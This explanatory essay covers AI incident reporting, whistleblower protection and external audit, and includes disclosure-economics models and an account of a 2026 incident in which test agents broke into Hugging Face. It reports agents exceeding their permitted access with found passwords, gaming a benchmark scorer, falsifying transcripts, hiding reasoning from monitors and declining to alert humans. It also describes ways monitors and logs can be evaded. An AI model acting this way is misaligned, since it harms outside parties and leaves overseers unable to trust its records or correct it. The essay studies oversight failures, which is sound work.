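# Independent incident reporting, whistleblowing and external audit as safeguards for correcting AI systems

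## What a correction channel is and who depends on it

A correction channel is the path by which news of a fault in an AI system reaches someone with the power to have it fixed or stopped. It includes the software that records what the system did, the people and programs that read the record, and the managers who decide how far a report should go. The path ends with an overseer, which may be a company board, a regulator, a court or, where nobody else acts, the public. The developer, meaning the company that trains and runs the system, usually owns most of the path.

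Users, insurers, investors and lawmakers depend on this channel without ever seeing it, because they base decisions on what developers tell them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that these outsiders bear the risks of systems they can hardly scrutinise. A developer's own directors are not much better placed, since they too rely on what staff report to them. Cars, aircraft and food often face stricter independent scrutiny than AI does, though in many cases that scrutiny began only after a major disaster.

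### Some terms

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools to run commands, edit files or browse web pages. It chooses each next step based on the results so far. Developers often run agents in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other machines so that mistakes stay inside it. The transcript is the record of what an agent did. It may include the agent's chain of thought, which is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. Researchers value the chain of thought because a plan to break a rule sometimes appears there in plain words.

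An evaluation is a test of a model under set conditions. OpenAI's *Trustworthy third party evaluations* sorts the claims that evaluations test into three groups: whether a model can plausibly do a given task, how well a safeguard holds up against a given behaviour or attack, and how different models compare under equal conditions. The result can be wrong even when everyone involved is honest. For example, a model may find a shortcut in the scoring program and score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

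Internal deployment means that a developer uses a model for its own work, before or instead of releasing it to customers. Outsiders cannot test a model while it is only used internally. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that both of these leading American developers have unreleased models far more powerful than any they have put on the market, citing more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with the debates inside the companies. Anthropic's spokesperson said in the article that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

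### One fault, followed along the channel

In an invented case, a developer gives an agent the overnight job of speeding up a slow data-processing program. The agent is only allowed to change files in one folder on one server. It finds an engineer's password in an old settings file, uses it to log in to a second, faster server, and runs the job there. Nothing breaks and the job finishes early, but this is still an incident because the agent acted outside its permitted limits. Before anyone can correct the fault, information about it has to pass five points.

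1. Logging software records the agent's commands, including the login. The news stops here if nobody switched on logging for that kind of command, or if the agent has write access to the log and deletes the line.
2. A monitor, which is often another AI model, scans the night's transcripts and flags this one. It may also miss it. The chain of thought might describe the second server as an approved one, or engineers might have made the monitor less sensitive after a month of false alarms.
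3. In the morning a researcher opens the flag, reads the transcript and writes two pages on what happened. The news stops if the flag is number 300 in a queue, if the researcher reads only an AI-written summary that leaves out the password, or if the researcher remembers what became of the last person who held up a release.
4. The researcher's manager decides whether the two pages go any further. A product built on the same model is due out in nine days. The manager can send the pages up whole, cut them to a line in a monthly summary, file them as a configuration error, or ask for more tests that will finish after the release.
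5. The board reads what arrives, or a regulator does if the law entitles it to such reports. It can suspend the agent, order a search for stored passwords or delay the product. The channel still fails if the overseer lacks the authority to do any of this, or the expertise to see why a borrowed password matters.

The five points are in series, so a break at any one of them is enough to stop a fault from being corrected. If each point passes on four out of five faults and the breaks are independent, only about one fault in three leads to action (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). In practice, the breaks will not be independent. A fault that threatens a profitable release is likely to meet resistance from both a cautious researcher and a cautious manager, and an agent that covers its tracks can evade the log, the monitor and the researcher together.

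Some of these breaks are gaps, such as the missing log or the long queue, which money and better software will fix. Others are filters, points where the party being judged can withhold, alter, delay or select the information. The manager responsible for the release can act as a filter, and so can the agent if it can edit its own log. The difference matters when designing a channel, because extra staff and storage do little about a party that has both a reason and the means to shape the report, or about a system that distorts the evidence without a motive.

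### The organisation as a filter

Commercial pressure affects the people in the middle of the channel. A developer competes on capability and speed, and also decides when its own system is too risky to release. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, and describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that they feared executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed a recent model's early training to allow for more security work. Companies therefore sometimes resist commercial pressure, but the public mostly has to rely on their own accounts of when they did.

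Developers also choose what to publish. Readers can rarely tell from public information exactly what conditions a company ran an evaluation under, or whether it softened or left out a bad result. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues that even a technically rigorous evaluation can mislead if it is reported selectively. That argument rests on incentives and on experience in other industries, and is not evidence of how often AI developers report selectively. In one case, OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but disclosed it only after independent researchers had brought it to light (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). The company has since conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosure.

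Confidentiality agreements prevent employees from going around their manager to report a concern, and employees were the first to make this widely known. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter endorsed by the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Eleven of the thirteen worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the four who were still there all signed anonymously.

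The signatories argued that AI companies know a lot that outsiders don't about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how serious different risks are. The companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, only weak duties to share this information with governments, and no duty to share it with civil society. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone outside the company. Ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal.

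One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign such an agreement, which would have barred him from disparaging OpenAI for life (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The company backed down after press coverage.

The letter asked companies to accept four principles. They would not forbid criticism about risks or punish it by withholding vested benefits. They would set up a verifiably anonymous process through which staff could reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They would support open criticism, as long as staff protected trade secrets. They would not retaliate against people who made confidential risk information public after other processes had failed. The letter added that once an adequate anonymous process existed,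 staff should try it before going public.

Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* reports OpenAI's reply that it already had an anonymous integrity hotline and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and company safety leaders. OpenAI also said it had to keep its technology out of the hands of malicious actors, which is a fair concern. But the hotline and the committee both belong to the company. They might get a report past an obstructive manager, but the regulator and the independent organisation would still have to wait for the company to pass it on.

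A federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers, introduced in May 2025, was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI denied that the firings had to do with raising safety concerns, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The public evidence does not show who is right, but colleagues who are unsure what they are allowed to say now have a reason to say less.

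### The AI system as a filter

The letter's four principles all concern companies. But employees can warn only of what they know, and an AI system can distort that knowledge before any manager gets involved. For example, a model that has learned to behave well only in situations that resemble tests will produce misleading test results, even without anything like a wish to deceive.

Some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to match, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for the research review that Bengio chairs. OpenAI warns on its alignment research site that a model might take limits on storing data as a sign that nobody is recording what it does, and might misbehave for that reason. Good behaviour under observation would be poor evidence of how such a model behaves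 unobserved. The sources who spoke to Mills went further and said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Outsiders have no data to check this claim. If it is true, the monitor in the invented case would read a tidy account of an approved server and raise no flag.

The evidence on altered records is firmer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found small-scale falsification in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated from the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face.

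AI systems also help to analyse the evidence about themselves, mainly because there is too much of it for people to read. METR gave much of its analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable. Developers also use the models under assessment for similar work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety document published with the model) disclosed that staff under time pressure had used the model to debug the software for its own evaluations. A forum post, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that a misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, could in this way influence the tests meant to measure it. For the later Opus 4.8, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. This weakens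 the confidence a reader can place in the verdict, although the paper adds that it does not show the model to be unsafe.

The two kinds of filter can also stack. A scrupulous company with a corrupted transcript will pass on false reassurance in good faith.

### Getting round the filters

Brundage and colleagues argue that developers could and should publish more, but that publication alone is not enough. Many of the important details are legitimately confidential. For example, a full account of how a company guards against the misuse of its model for biological weapons would help someone trying to get around those safeguards. Much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, and so have an interest in the demand for outside assessment. But their objection does not depend on their authority, because a company that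 publishes more still chooses what to publish.

Four safeguards aim to give the overseer independent information that the party being judged can't suppress or shape. Incident reporting sends accounts of incidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) to a body outside the developer, under rules that limit the developer's choice of what to disclose and when. Protected whistleblowing forbids retaliation against staff who report a danger, so that they can bypass their managers and confidentiality agreements. External audit gives an outside body access to non-public information, so that the overseer need not rely on what the developer selects or on an AI system's analysis of itself. Brundage and colleagues' scheme divides these audits into four levels of assurance. Adversarial review appoints people to try to disprove safety claims, to counter commercial pressure for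 reassuring answers and to catch systems that behave well only during tests.

Incident reporting and whistleblowing both depend on someone noticing a problem. In the borrowed-password case, a good whistleblower law would help the researcher whose manager held back the two pages. But if the agent had deleted the login from the log, the law would not help, because the two pages would never have been written. To discover the deletion, someone would have to check the second server's records against the first's.

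## Why a filtered report tells an overseer little

Comparing one server's records with another's gives the overseer a second source of information. The example below shows how much a second source helps when the first is filtered. Its figures are invented, because nobody outside the companies knows how often AI developers hold back bad news.

### One safety team, honest and filtered

A regulator must decide whether a developer may release a new AI system. Experience with similar systems suggests a 10 percent chance that this one has a serious fault. The developer's safety team catches 90 percent of serious faults and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of sound systems. The regulator either receives an alarm or does not, and the absence of an alarm counts as an all-clear.

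Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. With F for a fault and C for an all-clear, it reads:

P(F | C) = P(C | F) × P(F) / [P(C | F) × P(F) + P(C | no F) × P(no F)]

The rule takes all the cases in which the regulator would receive an all-clear and gives the share that contain a fault. Of 1,000 such systems, 100 have a serious fault and 900 do not. An honest safety team flags 90 of the faulty systems and clears the other 10. It also flags 45 sound systems and clears the other 855. The regulator therefore receives 865 all-clears, of which 10, or 1.2 percent, are wrong. An honest all-clear cuts the risk of a serious fault from 10 percent to about 1 percent.

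If managers suppress 80 percent of alarms, true and false alike, only 18 of the 90 true alarms reach the regulator, along with 9 of the 45 false ones. The regulator receives all-clears for the other 973 systems, of which 82, or 8.4 percent, have a serious fault. Its estimate before any report was 10 percent, so it learns almost nothing from an all-clear, even though the safety team is as good as before. Only 18 percent of real faults are reported to anyone outside the company who can act.

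Two-thirds of the alarms that get through are true (18 of 27), the same share as without suppression (90 of 135). Suppression removes the value of the all-clears, which are most of what an overseer receives. If managers held back true alarms more often than false ones, the alarms that got through would also be less reliable.

### Adding a weaker checker

The regulator brings in a second checker, who catches only 50 percent of serious faults and raises false alarms on 5 percent of sound systems. We assume for now that the second checker's misses are unrelated to the safety team's. If the second checker reports directly to the regulator, it finds 41 of the 82 faults that the safety team missed or the managers suppressed. The other 18 faults had already reached the regulator, so the total rises to 59 percent.

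The two checkers together find 95 of the 100 faults. If the second checker reports to the same managers as the first, and a single decision to suppress covers both sets of findings, the managers let through only a fifth of those 95 faults, or 19.

| Arrangement | Serious faults that reach the regulator | Chance of a fault when no alarm arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Honest safety team | 90% | 1.2% |
| Safety team, 80% of alarms suppressed | 18% | 8.4% |
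| Safety team that catches every fault, 80% of alarms suppressed | 20% | 8.2% |
| Safety team and second checker, one decision to suppress both | 19% | 8.4% |
| Safety team with 80% of alarms suppressed, second checker reporting directly | 59% | 4.6% |

Independence can therefore matter more than skill. With a perfect safety team, the regulator would learn of two more faults in every hundred, but with a mediocre checker that reports to it directly, it would learn of 41 more. Even a direct checker that found only one fault in 40 would help the regulator as much as perfecting the safety team.

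The gain from letting the second checker report directly, instead of through the managers, equals its catch rate multiplied by the suppression rate. Here that is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percentage points. If the developer suppresses no alarms, the direct line adds nothing, because 95 percent of faults reach the overseer either way.

Direct reporting also produces false alarms. When the second checker raises an alarm and the safety team reports no fault, the alarm is right in 41 cases and wrong in about 45 (5 percent of 891 sound systems). Since about 48 percent of these alarms point to a real fault, someone has to check them before the regulator acts.

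### What makes two sources independent

Two sources are independent here if, when a fault exists, silence from one does not make silence from the other more likely. With a direct line, both sources stay silent on 41 percent of faults (0.82 × 0.5). With one decision to suppress, both stay silent on 81 percent. The definition is limited to cases where a fault exists because two competent checkers will usually agree, and their agreement alone doesn't show that they depend on each other.

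A checker with a separate owner and a guaranteed right to report can still fail this test if the managers control which transcripts it sees. Suppose that whenever the managers suppress an alarm, they also withhold the relevant transcripts from the second checker. Then 72 of the 100 faults appear in neither report. The second checker can add only half of the 10 faults that the safety team missed, so the share of faults reported to the regulator falls from 59 percent to 23 percent.

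Sources can also share a failure that no one intended. An agent that edits its own log misleads everyone who relies on that log, inside or outside the company. The evaluators drawn from Opus 4.8's model family may be another example.

In this example, sharing a method does much less damage than sharing a filter. Even if the second checker found only faults that the safety team had also found, 58 percent would still reach the regulator. An outsider who merely repeats the developer's tests is therefore useful almost only when the developer suppresses results.

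Existing arrangements often leave the developer with some control over both the evidence and the report. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on how outside evaluators could work inside a developer, assumes that the evaluators share their full findings with the developer's staff before publishing. One option it describes gives the developer a limited time to point out factual errors and request redactions, while the evaluators keep editorial control. The developer could then delay a warning but not suppress it. Another option is to publish nothing, which might make developers more willing to take part, but the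 public couldn't judge the review and would still depend on the developer to learn what it found.

### Why silence doesn't give a developer away

In theory, an overseer could do without a second source by assuming the worst about whatever a developer left out, because the developer would then have every reason to leave nothing out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the idea with boxes of apples. A box holds between zero and 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may not lie but may stay silent or be vague. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. The seller foresees this and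 states the exact number.

Economists call this result unravelling. Sellers with the best products disclose first, which lowers the average quality of those who stay silent. The next best then disclose to escape that group, and so on until only the worst sellers have nothing to gain by disclosing.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party chooses what data to show a decision-maker. His examples included a regulated firm and its regulator. The proof is short:

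1. The firm can always disclose everything, so it will never choose a report that leaves the regulator with a lower opinion than the full truth would. The regulator's estimate is therefore never too low.
2. A rational regulator's estimates are correct on average.
3. Estimates that are never too low and correct on average can't be too high either. The regulator therefore ends up with the correct estimate every time.

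This argument depends on several conditions, and AI developers meet few of them. If they met them all, a developer that published no results on whether its model could help make biological weapons would lead readers to assume the worst possible results. It would then publish its results to correct that assumption.

**The overseer knows that the evidence exists.** Buyers of apples know that the seller has counted them. Milgrom acknowledged that his proof in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he didn't explore the case where the buyer can't verify it. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye asked why managers withhold information whose release wouldn't hurt the company's earnings. In his model, as summarised in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a sender may have no evidence, and a sender with evidence can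 pretend to have none. Unravelling then fails because a sender can't prove that it has no evidence.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems have a serious fault that a test detects perfectly, and developers publish every pass and hide every fail. If every developer runs the test, only faulty systems have no published result, so silence proves a fault. If only half run it, the systems with no published result are the 100 faulty ones and 450 sound ones that nobody tested. The chance that such a system is faulty drops to 18 percent. Inconclusive tests also make silence weaker evidence of a fault. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives an example in which a seller who knows that a product is poor stays silent and passes for one whose test was inconclusive.

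Outsiders rarely know which tests an AI developer has run or how many it abandoned. Often the developer really doesn't know about a problem, for instance when a model behaves well only during tests, so a false claim of ignorance is easier to believe. A developer can also avoid finding out. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) claims that companies design evaluations to confirm that a product is ready for launch, when they should be looking for as many failures as possible. The paper argues mainly from commercial incentives, so it doesn't establish how common the practice is.

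In the model in Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, the more likely investors are to learn whether a firm has received information, the worse the news has to be before the firm withholds it. By the same logic, an outside register of every safety test that a developer starts would be a partial remedy, because it would put pressure on the developer to publish its results even if the register listed no outcomes.

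The unravelling argument assumes that disclosure costs nothing. When it does cost something, firms with only mildly good news may gain too little to disclose it, and firms with bad news can hide among them. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) adds that a cost stops unravelling only if it outweighs what the firm gains by disclosing.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that disclosing details such as a safety filter's thresholds would let evaluators test an AI developer's safeguards more precisely, but could also help attackers get past them. Security may therefore be a good reason for a developer with excellent safeguards to stay silent, but a developer with poor safeguards can cite it too. Security is a weak excuse for withholding the minimal disclosure that the paper also describes, which is a high-level list of safety mechanisms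 and the categories of incident that the company tracks.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) says that embarrassment may make developers reluctant to share the results of stress tests on their safeguards when those results suggest that the safeguards are inadequate. In Grossman's market, withholding the results would backfire because buyers would infer that they were bad. But withholding them works for a developer as long as readers don't know that the stress test took place.

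Grossman limited his argument to true statements that everyone can easily check, such as the weight of a diamond. He excluded a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world because it isn't detailed enough to verify. A developer's statement that a model is safe to deploy isn't detailed enough either. A test score is, but outsiders can check it only if they can repeat the test on the same model, which they can't do when the company uses the model only internally.

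Grossman also proposed warranties for qualities that are hard to verify. Car buyers can't inspect how well a manufacturer built the engine, but they can see whether it breaks down. His model requires that the chance of a breakdown depend only on the seller's quality. But harm from an AI system also depends on its users and on attackers, and the worst harms could cost more than any company could pay.

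**The unravelling argument assumes that the overseer can respond to every difference in what it learns.** Grossman's buyer does this by paying a little more for each extra apple. A regulator may only be able to allow or block a release, and *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) notes that having so few choices can prevent full unravelling. A developer with a very safe system gains nothing by proving it if a vaguer report would also win approval. Developers with weaker systems can then send the same vague report.

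Limited attention has a similar effect. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only some of the seller's data, and found an equilibrium in which the seller always reports the most favourable items. The buyer can still infer that everything left out is no better than the worst item reported. A board that reads ten of 200 test results could draw the same inference if it knew about the other 190.

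Assuming the worst is therefore a sound policy when an overseer knows that a particular result exists, can check it, and can block a release if the developer withholds it. If the overseer doesn't know whether the developer ran a test, assuming the worst would punish a developer that honestly doesn't know the result as heavily as one that is hiding it.

### When the supervisor sides with the supervised

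Grossman and Milgrom treat the sender as a single person. In a company, news passes through several people, and the one whose job is to report a fault may have reasons to protect whoever caused it. The standard model of this problem, from Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985; journal version 1986), has a principal who wants information, a supervisor who collects it and an agent who does the work.

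In Tirole's example, a factory worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. A production engineer counts the faulty pieces in a sample and reports the number to the principal, who can't judge quality in time to base pay on it. If the principal can see every payment between the three, they can easily solve this by paying the engineer a flat wage, which removes any reason to lie, and paying the worker less when the report shows more faults.

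Suppose the worker and the engineer can make deals that the principal can't see. Each fault the engineer leaves out is worth money to the worker, and the two can share the gain, so the engineer will report whatever number brings in the most money, regardless of the sample. In this extreme case the principal can't obtain the information at any price and might as well not hire an engineer. Tirole pointed out that this isn't always so. If the principal can later observe some outcome related to quality, the engineer's pay can depend on it, which gives the engineer a reason to be strict.

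An AI developer has the same three levels, with the board as principal, the safety team as supervisor and the product group as agent. A regulator, an outside auditor and the developer fill the same roles. The hidden payments need not be money, and Tirole expected that most wouldn't be. A safety researcher might hope for a promotion, and an auditor for another contract. The supervisor's pay may also not be flat to begin with. Staff who hold equity, as Kokotajlo did at OpenAI, stand to gain from a smooth release without making a deal with anyone.

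The model leaves out conscience, since Tirole's supervisor cares only about income. Real staff sometimes act against their financial interest, as Kokotajlo did when he refused OpenAI's agreement. Tirole's evidence that supervisors shield the people they watch was also fairly thin. He called it "casual empiricism" and relied partly on a sociologist's studies of French workplaces, in which foremen mostly sided with their workers. The model is more useful for deciding where to look for collusion than for predicting how much there will be.

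Later work suggests that the form of the evidence matters. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, found that possible collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor reports "hard" information, which in such models means evidence the supervisor can hide but can't forge. That is a reason for overseers to ask for the underlying records as well as the safety team's verdict. An AI agent may be able to forge those records, as the falsifications in the Hugging Face transcripts showed, so a copy of the log on a machine the agent can't write to would be harder evidence.

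Records are no help if nobody looks for the fault. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a deal in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. An overseer who compares reports with records won't detect this, because the two will match. In an AI company, the equivalent would be a safety team that agrees to skip a test that might delay a release.

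Tirole also argued that long relationships make such deals easier to keep. He thought this helped explain why organisations hire consulting firms and why governments move civil servants between posts. For AI audits, it suggests changing auditors regularly and having someone other than the developer choose and pay them, a remedy researchers have since tested on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

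### Do outsiders only add noise?

Developers could object that their own staff know the systems best, because their safety researchers have seen the training data, the failed experiments and months of transcripts. On this view, an outsider with two weeks of access will miss the problems that matter and misread normal behaviour as dangerous, so independent sources mostly produce false alarms that distract the people who understand the system.

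The worked example shows that this objection is correct when the developer is honest. If the safety team's reports reach the regulator unfiltered, the second checker raises an alarm on about 48 systems that the safety team has cleared, and only 5 of those have a fault. That is about 10 percent, no higher than the regulator's estimate of the chance of a fault before anyone checked. When the developer suppresses 80 percent of the safety team's alarms, the same checker is right 48 percent of the time. Its alarms become more informative because it now also finds faults that the developer knew about and concealed.

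The objection therefore assumes that what insiders know reaches the overseer, which is the point in doubt. The safety team's reports can't settle it. In the example, an honest developer sends 135 alarms per 1,000 systems and one that suppresses alarms sends 27, but an honest developer with unusually sound systems could also send 27.

The regulator can check the outsider's alarms to help tell these cases apart. If about one in ten proves right, the regulator has some reason to trust the safety team's all-clears. If about half prove right, either the safety team is much weaker than it claims or someone is holding back its findings. The regulator would need dozens of checked alarms to distinguish the two rates with confidence. A leading developer releases only a few major models a year, so the regulator would have to compare alarms about individual faults and incidents instead of whole systems.

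## The Hugging Face incident: who could see what

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident left evidence in Hugging Face's server logs, OpenAI's internal alerts, the agents' transcripts and the messages the agents sent each other. An overseer can identify the filters by asking, for each piece of evidence, who held it, who could change it, and who decided how much of it others would see.

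### From a hacking test to an attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent has to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. Some of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw doesn't lead to the flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other came from that group.

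The agents ran in separate sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they shared a service for installing software. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible discovered that it could use this service to leave notes for other agents. More than 50 agents found the resulting message board within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's investigation with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

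Most of the messages were about cheating. Within four hours the agents had a way to produce the flag for any task, according to METR. But after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they believed the scoring program would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, but the agents spent days trying to fool it.

The agents turned to Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of earlier ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. The next day, agents got into the company's servers, and hundreds dropped other projects to join in. About 700 of the 1,200 agents eventually took part.

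Many agents wrote in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running, for reasons METR couldn't establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

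### Who noticed, and when

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the attack. The dates come from OpenAI's own account. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. The staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the software service as a message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.

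On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the service and took it offline. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents started a new message board the next day.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. The log had captured the activity, the monitor had flagged it and staff had read the alerts, but the news did not reach anyone who could have kept the tests switched off. The public evidence doesn't show why. The on-call staff may have misjudged something new, in which case clearer rules on what to escalate might help. Or they may have held the news back because they expected trouble for halting an important test. OpenAI has conceded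 that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But the only detailed account of these weeks is its own, and its agreement with METR did not cover why the news went no further.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. On 16 July, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion. It could not tell which model the agents used, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

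On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own network. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored on another company's service, and on 20 July they told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the passwords while dealing with the intrusion into its systems, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. This is how OpenAI learned that it was responsible, which Willison (2026) calls his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

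Hugging Face could see the intrusion but not its source, while OpenAI had the transcripts of the agents responsible but didn't know about the intrusion. OpenAI would probably have found the passwords even if Hugging Face had said nothing, because the alarm of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own network. But Hugging Face's announcement took away much of OpenAI's choice about when, or whether, to tell the public. OpenAI would otherwise have had that choice because California's reporting law did not cover the incident, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026).

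OpenAI now estimates that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. At the time, the company used such monitoring mainly on internal coding work and much less on research runs like these tests. This monitoring would have filled a gap at the second point of the channel, but it would not have changed the decision on 27 June to let the run continue, which staff made when they already knew about a message board.

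### What the agents did to the record

The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they tried to falsify them. METR and Redwood reviewed roughly 1,300 transcripts and found falsified entries in at least 96, or 7 percent. Each of these transcripts recorded a false result for some action, but every alteration the reviewers found was a test that was easy to spot.

The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and METR found little sign that they wanted to mislead people. But an altered transcript also misleads human readers.

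The figure of 96 is a minimum, because METR used an AI model to search for alterations and later came across some that the search had missed, including one by the agent that started the message board. The true number would be 120 if the search found 80 percent of the altered transcripts, and 192, or about 15 percent of the total, if it found half. METR expected the true share to be only somewhat higher than 7 percent, but it could not rule out larger or subtler alterations, which would be harder to detect by design.

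METR did have reason to doubt that many alterations had left no trace. If they had, it would have expected to also see attempts that were more skilled than these clumsy tests but still detectable. It also found no case of an agent successfully rewriting earlier entries in its transcript, although many had that goal. The agents seemed not to alter their chains of thought, where they often described plainly what they were trying to falsify. METR wasn't sure why. An agent that also concealed its reasoning would have been much harder to catch.

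The agents could also have tampered with the message board. OpenAI copied its contents on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the system that hosted it. METR thought the agents were unlikely to have changed the board much, because the attempts it saw had failed and they had little to gain. But METR had no transcripts from the days when the agents were most able to alter it.

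OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both can be true if the graders and monitors read a different record, or if OpenAI didn't observe the alterations METR found. An overseer would need to know which explanation is correct before relying on OpenAI's monitors. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and its agreement did not cover checking OpenAI's claims.

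### Why an OpenAI model read the evidence

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood carried out the investigation. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that AI models process, so the three could not have read them in the six days they had. AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that the public can also use, did most of the analysis for them. METR estimates that the agents used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free.

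The Sol agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself too much to check in full. The investigators read many messages and excerpts from many transcripts, but Sol had usually chosen the excerpts and so filtered the evidence they saw.

Sol had also taken part in the attack, so METR was in effect asking copies of a participant to assess the agents' actions. Sol accounted for about 5 percent of the agents involved, and an internal research model accounted for nearly all the others.

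Some of Sol's mistakes were ordinary. It left a large amount of data out of an early draft chart, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR noticed these errors only after some time and expected it had missed others.

Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen passwords to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second Sol agent to review the case. It replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because other agents on the message board had approved the behaviour. METR saw no clear lie in either answer, but warned that its own account might be too generous about the agents' reasoning and deception, and might exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents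 were.

METR could not rule out that Sol was deliberately misleading it, since during the attack Sol had worked with other agents on things it knew were forbidden. METR noticed no instance of Sol misleading it but wasn't confident that it would have.

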